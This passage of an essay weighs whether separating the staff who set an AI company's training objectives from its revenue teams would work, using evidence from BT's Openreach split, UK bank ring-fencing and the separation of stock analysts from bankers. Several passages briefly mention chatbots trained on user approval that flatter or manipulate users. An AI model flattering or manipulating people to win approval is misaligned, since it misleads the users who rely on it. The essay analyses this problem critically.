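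Separating the ranking team from the advertising team would have done little about that. Zuckerberg already wanted Facebook to grow, without prompting from advertising executives, and Stepanov's proposal failed because Zuckerberg judged it by MSI. At YouTube, too, the engineers who designed the ranking had argued for watch time, and two successive chief executives backed the billion-hour target. Goodrow's team would still have maximised watch time if it had worked separately and had no access to revenue figures.

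Separation could have changed what reached the chief executive. Facebook's integrity staff softened their own proposal after seeing how it affected sessions, and YouTube's employees learned not to make trouble. A team with its own budget and no usage target would have had less reason to do either. Zuckerberg could still have refused the stronger version of the experiment, but he would have known what it achieved.

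Google's search team had more of this independence, and used it to replace a metric that rewarded inefficient searching. The team succeeded against an executive of equal rank. When finance demanded more users, Thakur first thought of appealing to Pichai, who was responsible for both search quality and the company's revenue and could have sided with either of them.

A chief executive who controls the metric can also change it faster than anyone else. In 2018, Zuckerberg accepted a loss of 50 million hours of use a day without persuading a separate unit or waiting for its review. He could have removed the reshare bonus from the rest of the feed just as quickly.

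## What did separating telephone networks from their retail arms achieve?

Google's search engineers relied on company custom to shield them from revenue targets. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, instead separated its network from its retail business under pressure from the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, first in 2005 and more fully from 2017. Ofcom has published its findings throughout the process, so outsiders know far more about how this separation worked than about any AI company's reporting lines.

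### Why BT had a reason to treat rivals badly

In much of Britain only BT had a line into each home, so broadband firms such as Sky and TalkTalk had to rent lines from a competitor.

A regulator can cap the rent, but a landlord can also be slow with repairs. Cadman (2015), in *Remedies for Non-Price Discrimination*, a doctoral thesis on BT, uses a model by the economist Nicholas Economides to show why this matters. A rival's margin on each customer is

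p − s − w − r

where p is the retail price, w is the rent for the line, s is the cost of everything else and r is the cost of getting worse service than BT's own retail arm, for which r is zero. Suppose a household pays £20 a month, the line costs £10 and other costs come to £6. BT's retail arm keeps £4. If the rival's customers wait longer for repairs and will stay only for a £3 discount, the rival keeps £1, although both firms pay the same rent.

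In 2004 Ofcom wrote that BT's rivals had experienced twenty years of slow product development, inferior products and poor ordering processes. Yet its review found no explicit evidence of discrimination, and nobody had won a discrimination case against BT. The rules banned only "undue" discrimination, and BT could justify many differences in treatment on the grounds that it had built its network for a single company. Each difference might be small, but together they put rivals at a serious disadvantage.

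Cadman argues that expecting bad treatment from BT was enough to keep rivals from investing. Rivals could rent the bare copper line and connect it to their own equipment in BT's local exchange, which is called local loop unbundling. By mid-2005 they had done this in only 321 of 5,581 exchanges, and only 85,000 of Britain's eight million broadband lines were unbundled. France had more than two million unbundled lines.

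Firmer proof of discrimination comes from Poland, where the European Commission fined the former monopoly €127.6 million in 2011. One rival had waited 226 days for a draft contract that was due within three days.

### The 2005 undertakings

BT gave Ofcom legally binding undertakings to avoid an investigation by the Competition Commission. The first main commitment, equivalence of inputs, required BT to supply the same product to everyone, including its own retail arm, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same systems. "Same" meant "exactly the same", with exceptions for matters such as credit checks and national security.

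Until then, BT's retail arm had not used unbundled lines, so it lost nothing if the process for ordering them worked badly. Equivalence of inputs was meant to expose BT to the faults its rivals complained about.

BT also agreed to put the network into a new division, Openreach, with several protections:

- Its chief executive reported only to BT's chief executive and did not sit on the group's operating committee.
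- Its staff worked in separate offices, and their pay depended on Openreach's own objectives.
- They could not pass commercial information to the rest of BT, apart from named exceptions.
- An Equality of Access Board watched for breaches.

This was functional separation, since Openreach remained part of BT. Rivals who bought from it still signed their contracts with BT.

In 2005, Ofcom also cut the maximum price of an unbundled line by 85% and created an independent adjudicator to make the ordering process work. Any estimate of Openreach's effect on what happened next has to allow for both changes.

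### Operational and strategic discrimination

Ofcom's *Strengthening Openreach’s strategic and operational independence* (2016) reports that rivals' share of broadband connections using unbundled lines rose from 2% in 2005 to 40% in 2015, and concludes that the measures had "broadly addressed" the original concern. Ofcom also found no significant difference between BT's retail businesses and rivals in how often Openreach accepted their requests for new products or how long it took.

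However, Ofcom reported in February 2016 that BT had broken the undertakings in a non-trivial way 59 times in ten years, without the steady decline in breaches that the regulator had expected.

Equal treatment also did not ensure good service. Openreach's service was too often "equivalently poor" for all providers, although Ofcom had assumed that BT's retail arm would demand good service and that every provider would benefit. In 2012/13, Openreach finished only 60% of repairs to unbundled lines on time. Ofcom introduced minimum standards in 2014, and by late 2015 the figure was 76%.

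BT also had to decide how to divide shared costs between its products. Ofcom found errors and inappropriate rules in this accounting, almost all of which put too much cost on regulated services. In 2013 BT changed its rules in a way that moved costs out of a market Ofcom had just reviewed and into one it was still reviewing. These were obscure technical choices, and BT could offer a reason for each, but most of them favoured BT. Staff who set reward weights at an AI company have similar room to make choices that are hard to fault individually.

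All these problems involve operational discrimination, which means giving a rival worse service on the existing network. Cadman (2016) contrasts this with strategic discrimination, in which the owner designs the network to suit itself. By his account of Ofcom's findings, functional separation worked well against operational discrimination but did not prevent strategic discrimination.

Openreach could approve investments only up to £75 million. BT's board decided on anything larger, including how far to extend fibre and which technology to use. In January 2015 BT announced its plan for ultrafast broadband, including the technology and targets, before consulting the industry. Rivals would have equal access to the new network but had little say in its design.

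Openreach also lacked the means to assess new technology and products on its own. BT's research group did most of the planning for new network technology, and a shared technology department assessed requests for new products, including requests from rivals. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Openreach had some formal authority but depended on BT for the knowledge needed to use it.

BT replied that Openreach had to make commercial decisions without considering BT's retail business, that Openreach managers' pay did not depend on group results, and that Openreach's share of the group's capital spending had grown. Ofcom answered that BT still had a reason to favour itself. Ofcom's argument about the risk is persuasive, but it had less evidence of actual harm. It showed that BT made the big decisions largely alone, but not that a different network would have served the public better.

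### What Openreach's board can decide

Ofcom wanted Openreach to become a company with its own board. It did not pursue a complete break-up, partly because of the likely cost to BT's pension scheme, but kept that option open. In July 2016 BT offered a board that would really have been a committee, and BT's chief executive would still have chosen the head of Openreach. Ofcom rejected the offer and prepared to impose its plan.

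BT conceded in March 2017. Its announcement, published by London South East (2017), and the comparison in Ofcom (2017) show how much the terms had changed.

| | Undertakings of 2005 | Commitments of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A division of BT | A company that BT owns entirely |
| Chief executive | Reports to BT's chief executive | Appointed by Openreach's board, subject to BT's veto, and reports to its chair |
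| Spending | Openreach approves investments below £75 million | Openreach's board sets annual and medium-term plans within BT's financial framework |
| Network technology | BT's board makes the main choices | Openreach's board chooses, within BT's strategy |
| Ownership of the network | BT | BT |

Most members of Openreach's new board are independent of BT. Openreach can also discuss joint investments with BT's rivals confidentially, which removes one way for BT to learn their plans. But BT's *Governance Protocol* (2018) reserves some matters for BT's own boards, and Openreach's chief executive still answers to BT's chief executive on certain legal duties. BT therefore decides roughly how much money Openreach gets and for what broad purposes, while Openreach decides how to spend it.

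Cadman doubted that this would change much. He saw no reason for Openreach to invest more as a subsidiary than as a division, because a new legal form does not affect demand for fibre, the cost of laying it or the risk of losing money.

Investment in full-fibre broadband rose sharply. Coverage grew from 6% of the UK in 2018 to more than 60% by 2024, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring Openreach’s independence* (2024). UKRN's *Fibre broadband investment (Ofcom)* gives a later figure of 78% of homes. This growth appears to contradict Cadman's prediction, though legal separation was only one of several changes. Ofcom also made it easier for rivals to run fibre through Openreach's ducts and along its poles, and three quarters of premises now have at least one alternative to Openreach's network. Openreach may have built faster because competitors were building in the same places.

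In its latest annual findings, from September 2025, Ofcom reported that the commitments "continue to be working well", with few breaches and no new formal investigations. The findings appear in Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), a case log that the regulator keeps up to date. Ofcom designed the remedy it is judging, so it has some reason to be generous, though it does invite BT's rivals to submit complaints.

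After nine years of BT's separation commitments, Ofcom still sets prices and quality directly wherever it thinks competition is too weak. Its market review of March 2026 again found that BT has significant market power in several markets, as ISPreview's *Ofcom Set Out 2026 Market Review Changes to Boost UK Gigabit Broadband* (2026) reports. For the next five years, Ofcom will cap the price of Openreach's broadband services up to 80 Mbit/s, twice the speed that the previous cap covered, according to TelecomTV's *Ofcom finds even ground with FTTX update*. It also kept minimum service standards and extended its limits on geographic discounts.

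### How much did separation itself contribute?

Cadman's thesis makes a serious attempt to separate the effects of the undertakings and the price cut. A firm that installs equipment in an exchange has to cover a fixed cost, so it needs enough potential customers nearby. Cadman looked for the marginal exchange, where an entrant would do equally well installing its own equipment or reselling BT's service. If rivals have less to fear from BT, smaller exchanges become worth entering.

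| | Additional exchanges worth entering | Additional share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Undertakings | 282 to 951 | 6 to 31 percentage points |
| Price cut | 796 | 11 percentage points |

The undertakings did an estimated one-half to three times as much as the price cut to extend competition. That range is too wide to show which mattered more, but even the low estimate is a worthwhile gain.

The estimate covers the undertakings as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of Openreach's separate management on rivals' confidence from that of equivalence of inputs, the rule that BT must use the same products as its rivals. The new adjudicator was also improving the ordering process during the same period, which may explain part of the result. These distinctions matter to anyone hoping to copy the arrangement, because a reorganisation is much easier to copy than equivalence of inputs.

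Sidak and Vassallo, in *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers?*, are more critical, arguing that falling investment and customer satisfaction outweighed the benefit of lower prices. They compared 34 OECD countries from 2008 to 2010, predicting each country's broadband price from its income and from prices in countries of similar wealth. British broadband cost $24.71 a month in 2010, 16% to 19% less than their models predicted, which they accept as a benefit of separation.

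Even the benefit is uncertain, because the price data begin three years after the undertakings, which rules out a before-and-after comparison for Britain. An 85% cut in the price of unbundled lines could also have made broadband cheaper without any separation.

Their main evidence of harm is that British telecoms investment fell by an average of 15.9% a year between 2005 and 2010, while the OECD total stayed flat. The annual figures make this less convincing.

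| Year | UK telecoms investment, billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 18.8 |
| 2006 | 17.7 |
| 2007 | 18.9 |
| 2008 | 10.8 |
| 2009 | 8.0 |
| 2010 | 7.9 |

The timing gives little reason to blame Openreach in particular for the collapse in investment. Investment was slightly higher in 2007, Openreach's second year, than before the division existed. It collapsed during the financial crisis, when the pound also lost about a fifth of its value against the dollar. Separation could still have had a delayed effect, since companies plan networks years ahead, and the crisis alone doesn't explain why Britain did so much worse than the OECD as a whole.

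Sidak and Vassallo also compare the $29.6 billion of investment that Britain supposedly missed with consumer gains of about $2 billion from cheap broadband. But investment is a cost, and what consumers lost depends on what the money would have bought them.

Their claim about satisfaction conflicts with their own figures. The share of broadband customers satisfied with their provider's service rose from 60% in 2009 to 62% in 2012. Among companies that used Openreach's lines, the average rose from 56% to 67%, and the gap between them and Virgin Media, which had its own network, halved. The comparison includes no survey from before 2005.

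They have a stronger case on fibre. By June 2012 only 0.05% of British households had a fibre connection all the way to the home, because Openreach had chosen the cheaper option of running fibre to street cabinets and using old copper for the rest. Cadman found that BT was three to ten times more likely to install fibre where rivals used unbundled lines than where Virgin Media was present. This suggests that competition from rivals using its lines encouraged BT to upgrade, though BT and those rivals may have preferred the same profitable districts.

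### The hold-up argument, and who paid for it

Critics of separation had predicted on theoretical grounds that it would weaken investment. If a network company builds something expensive at a retailer's request, the retailer can then refuse to pay the agreed price, knowing that what was built has no other use. A network company that foresees this "hold-up" will invest less. An integrated firm avoids the problem because it does its own retailing.

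Cadman replies that the argument holds only if there is a single buyer. If Sky refused to pay for a faster line, Openreach could sell it to TalkTalk, and Sky would lose customers while it waited for a discount. The reply works for telecoms, but an objective-setting team inside an AI company usually has only one customer, the company's own product division. If the team spent three months training a less flattering model and the product division declined to launch it, the team would have no other customer for it. Separation might then make the team cautious about proposing anything the product division could dislike.

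Companies with a stake in the outcome funded much of this debate. Verizon, an American telephone company that opposed separation, supported a 2009 paper by Crandall, Eisenach and Litan that warned of harm to investment. Two other critical papers appear to have received funding from Telstra, which was resisting separation in Australia. One was by Martin Cave, who devised the scale of degrees of separation.

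These details come from Cadman, who discloses that he once worked for BT's rival Cable & Wireless on a report about the benefits of separating BT. The 40% figure for rivals' connections comes from a benchmarking report that BT commissioned, and that report supported BT's case that the existing arrangement worked. Sidak and Vassallo's article names no funder. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to the exchange counts and repair times than to either side's theory.

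### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand went further in 2011, when the network arm of Telecom New Zealand became a separately owned company, Chorus. Ofcom notes that the government, like Australia's, required the split as a condition of public funding for fast broadband rather than as a remedy for unfair competition. Because the funding and the change in ownership came together, the effects of the split can't be separated from those of the funding.

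Separate ownership removes the network's reason to favour one retailer. But Ofcom argued that a fully independent Openreach would still have had little reason to improve its service or replace old copper lines, because its customers had no alternative supplier. Ofcom expected to keep regulating the company even after a break-up.

The US Federal Communications Commission moved away from separation. In 1980 it ordered AT&T to sell computer-based services, such as data processing, only through a separate subsidiary, so that it couldn't use its telephone monopoly to squeeze out competitors. In 1986 the commission decided that duplicate staff and equipment were costing too much and delaying useful services such as voicemail. It let the telephone companies integrate these businesses again if they followed accounting rules and gave competitors fair access to the network. An appeals court found fault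 with the commission's reasons in 1990 and again in 1994.

The American episode supports the case for integration to some extent, since a regulator that had chosen separation came to think its costs were too high. However, the regulator replaced separation with rules that competitors could help enforce.

### What rivals could see and chatbot users can't

BT's rivals were large companies with engineers and lawyers. They knew when an Openreach technician missed an appointment, and could take a pattern of missed appointments to the adjudicator or to Ofcom. They still have this kind of evidence. *Telecommunications Adjudicator update for September 2025* (Office of the Telecommunications Adjudicator, 2025) says that in 2025 they agreed eight measures of fibre service with Openreach, to be reported monthly. But they could not see BT's cost accounts, and it took Ofcom's own review to find the errors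 there.

Chatbot users have no comparable evidence. Researchers can test a model for flattery across thousands of conversations, but they have to guess at what causes it.

Equivalence of inputs also let everyone compare what BT supplied to rivals with what it supplied to itself. An AI company could keep a promise to give every user the same model as its own staff even if that model flattered all of them. An objective-setting team would therefore need a standard for treating users well, because treating them equally wouldn't be enough.

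Strategic discrimination is a closer parallel. Suppose an AI company gave an independent team full control of its reward weights, while its executives still decided whether to build a coding assistant or a companion for lonely people, how much computing power the product would get and when it had to be ready. The team could make the companion less manipulative, but the choice of product would already reflect much of the company's commercial purpose. Openreach was in that position for a decade. It had the right to run the network fairly but little say over which network BT built.

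BT also accepted an independent board only when Ofcom threatened to impose one. An AI company that voluntarily separated its objective-setting team could undo the separation as easily as Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team.

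## What has ring-fencing banks achieved, and at what cost?

Since 1 January 2019, Britain's largest banks have had to keep everyday banking for households and small businesses in a separate legal entity from their investment banks. Parliament ordered this separation, whereas Ofcom negotiated with BT for years over Openreach. Researchers have measured how the separation changed the banks' lending, and the government is already loosening the rules.

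### What the fence separates

A large bank takes deposits, lends out much of the money, and handles payments such as wages and rent. It may also run an investment bank, which trades securities and helps companies issue them. If one legal entity does all of this, a big trading loss can threaten people's current accounts, and the government may feel it has to rescue the whole bank, as the British government did in 2008.

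In 2010 the government set up the Independent Commission on Banking under the economist Sir John Vickers, and in 2011 the commission recommended ring-fencing. *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2021) lists the benefits the commission expected. The authorities would be able to deal with a failing bank without public money, shocks elsewhere in the financial system would be less likely to disrupt retail services, and banks would take fewer risks if they no longer expected a bail-out.

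Parliament passed the ring-fencing law in 2013. It applied to groups with more than £25 billion of retail deposits, and five now have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. Within each group, only the ring-fenced bank may take deposits from individuals and small businesses, provide their overdrafts and handle their payments. With some exceptions, it may not trade on its own account, underwrite securities or lend to other financial institutions. The same parent still owns the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group, so this is legal separation, as at Openreach after 2017.

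### Who runs a ring-fenced bank

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets the governance rules. Its general rule requires a ring-fenced bank to ensure it can make decisions independently of the rest of its group.

At least half of a ring-fenced bank's directors, not counting the chair, must be independent non-executives, meaning outsiders who do not help run the business. The chair must also be independent and can't chair any group company outside the fence. No more than a third of the board may be employees or directors of such companies. On a board of eleven, at least six people must be independent and at most three may hold such posts.

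The definition of independence excludes anyone who worked for the group in the previous five years, had a material business relationship with it in the previous three years, or has served on one of its boards for more than nine years. It also excludes anyone associated with a shareholder who has significant influence over the parent. But an independent director may also sit on the parent's board as a non-executive, within the one-third limit. OpenAI's safety committee similarly overlaps with the company's board.

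Other rules cover managers, money and services.

| Subject | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Executives | A senior manager on the ring-fenced bank's board can't be an executive director elsewhere in the group, with narrow exceptions |
| Risk and audit | The bank has its own chief risk officer and head of internal audit, who can't do the same job for the wider group |
| Pay | Only non-executives sit on the pay committee, and its chair can't chair a pay committee outside the fence |
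| Dealings with the group | The bank deals with the rest of the group only on terms that unrelated companies would accept |
| Services | Regular services from the group must come from inside the fence or from a company that does nothing except supply services |
| Income | The bank must avoid depending on income that it would lose if the rest of the group failed |
| Dividends | The bank must notify the PRA before it pays money to the rest of the group |

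Under the rule on dealings with the group, the bank's board must approve a written policy that covers pricing and disputes, and review it every year. Internal auditors test some of the transactions for compliance annually and every type at least once in three years. This gives supervisors records to inspect if they suspect favouritism.

The pay rules are weaker. They forbid pay that encourages excessive risk but allow staff to receive shares in another group company, including the parent. Managers of a ring-fenced bank can therefore have a personal stake in the investment bank's profits, just as Google's search engineers had a stake in advertising revenue.

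There is little evidence about how well the governance rules work. National Law Review reports that the PRA judged its rules on boards, pay, staffing and risk to be functioning well. The PRA had also modified the governance rules for particular banks, according to Financial Institutions News' *PRA reviews ring-fencing rules* (2024). One respondent to a government consultation said that appointing non-executives had made the organisation more aware of the ring-fenced bank's affairs, while others said the requirements were costly and restricted the choice of directors. These opinions come from the regulator that wrote the rules and the industry that pays to follow them. An AI company would learn more from data on how often ring-fenced boards had refused something their parent companies wanted.

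### Is the retail bank safer?

The law required an independent review of ring-fencing. The review panel, led by Sir Keith Skeoch, concluded in its final report, *Ringfencing and proprietary trading regime* (2022), that ring-fencing had helped to make large retail banks safer and potentially easier to supervise and wind up. The costs of restructuring and compliance were broadly in line with official estimates, and the panel found no evidence of banks undermining or circumventing the ring-fence. But none of the five groups had failed since 2019, so the panel could not observe whether ring-fencing achieves its main purpose of protecting retail banking when a group fails.

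Lenders' behaviour provides a less direct test. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamțu and Thanassoulis, 2026) uses confidential data on repos, very short loans that banks secure with government bonds. Repo lenders often deal with several banks on the same day under nearly identical conditions, so the study could compare what a lender charged each bank.

Ring-fenced groups borrowed overnight at rates 3.5% below the median, and their ring-fenced subsidiaries at about 10% below. If the median were 1%, for example, a group would pay 0.965% and its ring-fenced subsidiary about 0.9%. The rest of the group paid roughly the usual rate. The discount grew during periods of stress such as the Covid pandemic, when lenders had most reason to worry about being repaid.

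Some banks told the Treasury that they had not noticed any such discount, or that they thought their size explained their cheaper funding. The transaction data are better evidence than the banks' impressions, and a discount this small would be easy to miss.

Erten and colleagues also found that a bank could not get the discount by voluntarily setting up a domestic retail subsidiary. The law requires the ring-fenced bank to hold enough liquid assets for itself and restricts how far the group can draw on them, so lenders have reason to believe the money will still be there in a crisis. An AI company would have trouble winning the same trust with a voluntary separation that its executives could undo.

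### Where the lending went

Deposits are a cheap source of money, and before ring-fencing a banking group could use them to support its investment bank. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) examines what happened when the law stopped this. Chavaz and Elliott both worked at the Bank of England when they began the research.

Large and small banks differ in many ways besides ring-fencing, so the researchers relied on two other comparisons. The first was between banking groups. Some of the five groups had much more investment banking than others, so the fence changed their funding more. The second was between loans of different lengths. A one-year loan made in January 2017 would be repaid before the fence took effect, while a four-year loan made the same day would run for about half its life afterwards. A bank that expected the fence to change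 its costs should therefore have altered the terms of the longer loan more. Comparing loans made by the same bank at the same time also removes the effect of events such as the Brexit referendum, provided that they affected all of the bank's lending equally.

According to the 2021 draft of their paper, deposits rose on average by 18 percentage points as a share of the ring-fenced banks' funding and fell by 45 points as a share of the non-ring-fenced banks' funding.

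| Change in the share of funding from deposits | Associated change in lending |
|---|---|
| Up 22 points in the ring-fenced bank | Mortgage rates 0.2 percentage points lower, and a market share 3.3 points higher for a given type of mortgage |
| Down 11 points outside the fence | Syndicated loans 6% smaller, and participation in 15% fewer of them |

Ring-fenced banks offered cheaper mortgages without loosening their lending standards, and took customers from smaller banks outside the regime. For a household with a £200,000 mortgage, a rate 0.2 points lower saves about £400 in the first year. The smaller banks responded by moving towards riskier mortgages, which paid them more.

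The law made household credit cheaper and corporate credit scarcer, concentrated the mortgage market among the largest banks, and shifted some risk to banks it did not cover. Chavaz and Elliott doubt that separation reduces the largest banks' importance to the financial system. Their results don't settle whether ring-fencing was worthwhile, because they measure lending in normal times and the main benefit of ring-fencing should come in a crisis.

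The pursuit of revenue could shift in a similar way at an AI company. If executives kept the growth team away from reward signals but left its targets unchanged, the team would have more reason to seek growth through system prompts, notifications or the choice of products. The effect on competition might differ, because ring-fencing gave the large banks cheaper funding for mortgages, whereas a lab that stopped training for user approval might lose users to one that continued.

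### Is the fence out of date?

Since the crisis, regulators have required banks to hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses. They have also developed a procedure called resolution, in which the Bank of England takes charge of a failing bank and sells or restructures it so that essential services continue. Critics of ring-fencing argue that these reforms now serve its purpose. The Skeoch panel thought resolution was becoming a more comprehensive answer than ring-fencing to the problem of banks that are "too big to fail". It suggested a power to release a bank from the ring-fencing rules once the authorities judged that they could resolve it safely.

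HM Treasury's *Aligning the ring-fencing and resolution regimes* (2023) summarises the replies to a government request for evidence. There were only 14, and 11 came from banks, other deposit-takers and their trade associations. Several respondents complained about paying for duplicate systems, or about rules that kept them from using deposits for other kinds of lending. Others argued that the fence makes complex groups easier to understand and to restructure after a failure. Respondents broadly agreed that the panel's suggestion would be hard to carry out, because a bank might have to move in and out of the regime if the authorities changed their judgement of it.

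When Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary failed in March 2023, the Bank of England sold it to HSBC's ring-fenced bank, and the authorities had to modify the ring-fencing rules to complete the sale. Critics of ring-fencing said this showed that the rules were too rigid, while defenders said the year's bank failures showed the danger of relying on resolution alone. The sale did show that resolution can work, but the subsidiary was much smaller than Barclays or HSBC.

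In Mondaq's *UK ring-fencing reform*, the law firm A&O Shearman argues that later regulation has largely achieved the aims of ring-fencing, and that the regime makes British banks less competitive abroad. In a House of Lords debate in July 2026, the Conservative opposition called the regime "no longer fit for purpose" and said that other rules had superseded it, according to Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

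Defenders of ring-fencing still rely largely on the argument Vickers's commission made in 2011, that the authorities should separate essential services before a crisis rather than during one. ICAEW's *To ring-fence or not to ring-fence* notes that defenders also say ring-fencing has given British borrowers cheaper funding, a claim that Chavaz and Elliott support for mortgages but not for large companies. The Guardian columnist Nils Pratley warned in *Tread carefully with reform of bank ringfencing, chancellor* (2025) that abolishing the regime would risk another financial crisis.

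The disagreement is mainly about how much to trust a procedure that the authorities have never used on one of the five groups. Critics are probably right that some ring-fencing rules duplicate newer ones. But the wider argument that capital rules make the fence unnecessary is harder to defend while regulators are relaxing those rules. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital in December 2025, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. In November 2026 it said the PRA would consult on lower requirements for domestic lending, as Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports. It added that going much further "would risk financial instability".

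### How the rules have loosened

The government began to relax ring-fencing six years after it took full effect. In February 2025 it raised the threshold from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion, exempted retail-focused groups that do little trading, and let ring-fenced banks offer more products.

HM Treasury's May 2026 review, *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, proposes a "New Growth Allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks carry out some activities the regime prohibits. It estimates that this could provide up to £80 billion of financing. The Treasury argues that a growing company may need a product the ring-fenced bank can't offer, and then has to move to a part of the group where funding is more expensive. Between 2010 and 2019, deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than funding from financial markets. On a £10 million loan, that difference would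 be £70,000 a year if the bank passed it all on to the borrower.

The July consultation paper, also called *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), sets the allowance at 10% of a bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk. Risk weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe one of the same size. Because business done under the allowance also counts towards the total, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets could add about £11.1 billion, which is 10% of the new £111.1 billion total. Banks would have to publish how they used the allowance.

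On the same day, the PRA confirmed that it intended to consult on deleting its rules on the services a ring-fenced bank receives from the rest of its group. These rules restrict who may supply the bank and forbid contracts that let a supplier stop because another group company is in trouble. The PRA now has separate rules to keep critical services running during a resolution, and the consultation is meant to establish whether those rules provide enough protection.

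The Treasury did refuse some banks' request to move funding across the fence without holding capital against the risk. These banks wanted the change partly because their ring-fenced banks had more cash than they could use, but other banks worried that it would damage depositors' confidence. The Treasury decided that it would make the two sides more dependent on each other and undermine the regime. The proposals therefore loosen the fence considerably but leave its main financial barrier in place.

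Some of the changes need a new law. The Financial Services and Markets Bill reached the House of Commons from the Lords on 15 September and was at committee stage there by 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The consultation closed on 8 September, and the Treasury expects to put the final regulations before Parliament in 2027.

The Bill could also affect the governance rules. The current law, *Part 9B Ring-fencing*, lists subjects on which the PRA must make rules, including independent directors and pay. The Treasury wants to delete many of these subjects. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the PRA would then have to make further ring-fencing rules only if existing provisions, taken together, were insufficient. The PRA's July proposal concerns shared services, not boards, but the new law would make it easier for the PRA to drop other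 rules later.

Revisions to ring-fencing have consistently loosened it, although updating an old rule doesn't always weaken it. Deposits have grown since 2013, for example, so a fixed threshold would gradually have caught smaller banks. Ring-fencing has been loosened because banks pay for it every year and can show ministers what it costs, while most of its benefit would come in a crisis that may not happen for decades. A team set up inside an AI company after a scandal like the GPT-4o update would have the same difficulty. If the team did its job well, executives would see delayed launches and lower user return rates but few of the incidents it had prevented.

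### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Ring-fencing is meant to contain losses, not to protect decisions about what a product should optimise. A ring-fenced bank still has a commercial interest in selling mortgages and overdrafts. Its independent directors protect it from the rest of the group, but the rules do not make them responsible for deciding whether a product is good for the customer. Ring-fencing also does not prevent bad decisions within the bank. Much of the damage to British banks in 2007 and 2008 came from imprudent lending, and a ring-fenced bank could still do a good deal of that lending today.

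The two sides of a bank are also easier to tell apart than those of an AI company. Parliament could list the activities that belong on each side, and most of what crosses between them is money, which leaves a record. An AI company can't divide a reward weight between two departments, and a product manager can influence it in a conversation that leaves no transaction for an auditor to check. The rule on market terms has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can say what an unrelated company would have paid for a reward weight.

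A ring-fenced bank also has its own customers, capital and income. The PRA's rule on income dependence works because the bank can earn enough from mortgages and other lending to survive if the rest of the group fails. An objective-setting team earns nothing and depends entirely on the company whose commercial interests it may have to resist. Independent directors and a separate pay committee could give such a team some protection, but its money would still come from the revenue units.

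## Does separation protect professional judgement from sales pressure?

Stock analysts, credit raters, bank risk officers and auditors all make judgements that some of their colleagues would like to influence. Regulators have tried to protect these judgements by separating the people who make them from the people who bring in revenue. The most detailed evidence is about analysts, whose bias fell sharply at the investment banks that US regulators punished but persisted at banks that only had to follow new industry rules.

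### How bankers influenced analysts

A large investment bank employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. It also employs bankers who earn fees by helping companies issue shares and bonds or take over other companies. A company choosing a bank for a large deal would rather not hire one whose analyst is telling investors to sell the company's shares.

According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, investigators alleged after the technology boom of the late 1990s that bankers had influenced analysts' pay by evaluating them, had a say in which companies they covered, and implicitly promised clients favourable research. At one point in the boom, analysts issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell.

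Ten firms agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement in April 2003, and two more accepted similar terms in 2004. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion and promised to reorganise:

- Analysts and bankers would have separate offices and reporting lines.
- Bankers would have no say in analysts' pay or appraisals, or in which companies they covered.
- Senior managers would set the research budget without input from bankers and without regard to banking revenue.
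- Analysts would not help to win banking business.
- The two sides could discuss deals only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present, which the industry calls chaperoning.

In 2002, the industry's self-regulators began writing rules for all firms. These rules stopped bankers from supervising analysts and banned pay tied to particular deals, but did not include terms like the settlement's on budgets and coverage.

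### What happened to the bias

The ratio of buy to sell recommendations fell from 35:1 in mid-2000 to 3:1 in June 2003. This is poor evidence for separation, because the fall began as technology shares were collapsing and ended only two months after the ten firms settled.

A better test compares analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company with analysts whose firms did not. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) makes this comparison for two periods, November 2000 to August 2002 and September 2002 to December 2004. In the first period, analysts were more likely to recommend a company's shares if their firm had recently underwritten them. In the second period, the chance of an optimistic recommendation no longer depended on such ties.

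Part of the bias survived, however, because analysts with banking ties were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations. In a working version of the paper, Wang, Kadan and their co-authors report that analysts in general avoided pessimism about companies that had recently sold shares, and that those with banking ties avoided it even more.

Recommendations also became less informative overall. Optimistic ones became more informative once they were rarer, but neutral and pessimistic ones became less so. Many firms had replaced a five-step rating scale with a three-step one, which may partly explain the overall decline.

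*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared the 12 settlement firms with other banks. According to Larocque's (2017) summary, the study covered 1998 to 2009 and measured how far each recommendation differed from the median for the same stock. An analyst who rated a share "buy" when most rated it "hold" was one step above the median. The study also counted ties from bond issues and merger advice, which earlier research had mostly left out.

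Before the settlement, analysts favoured their firms' clients both at the 12 banks in the settlement and at the other banks. Afterwards the bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks.

Most of the remaining bias at the settlement firms came from analysts who had worked there before 2003. Their replacements showed no bias, although new analysts at the other banks did. Corwin and colleagues suggest that the settlement firms had changed their culture, hiring or training. If so, an AI company that moved the same researchers into a new department might have to wait years for the separation to take full effect.

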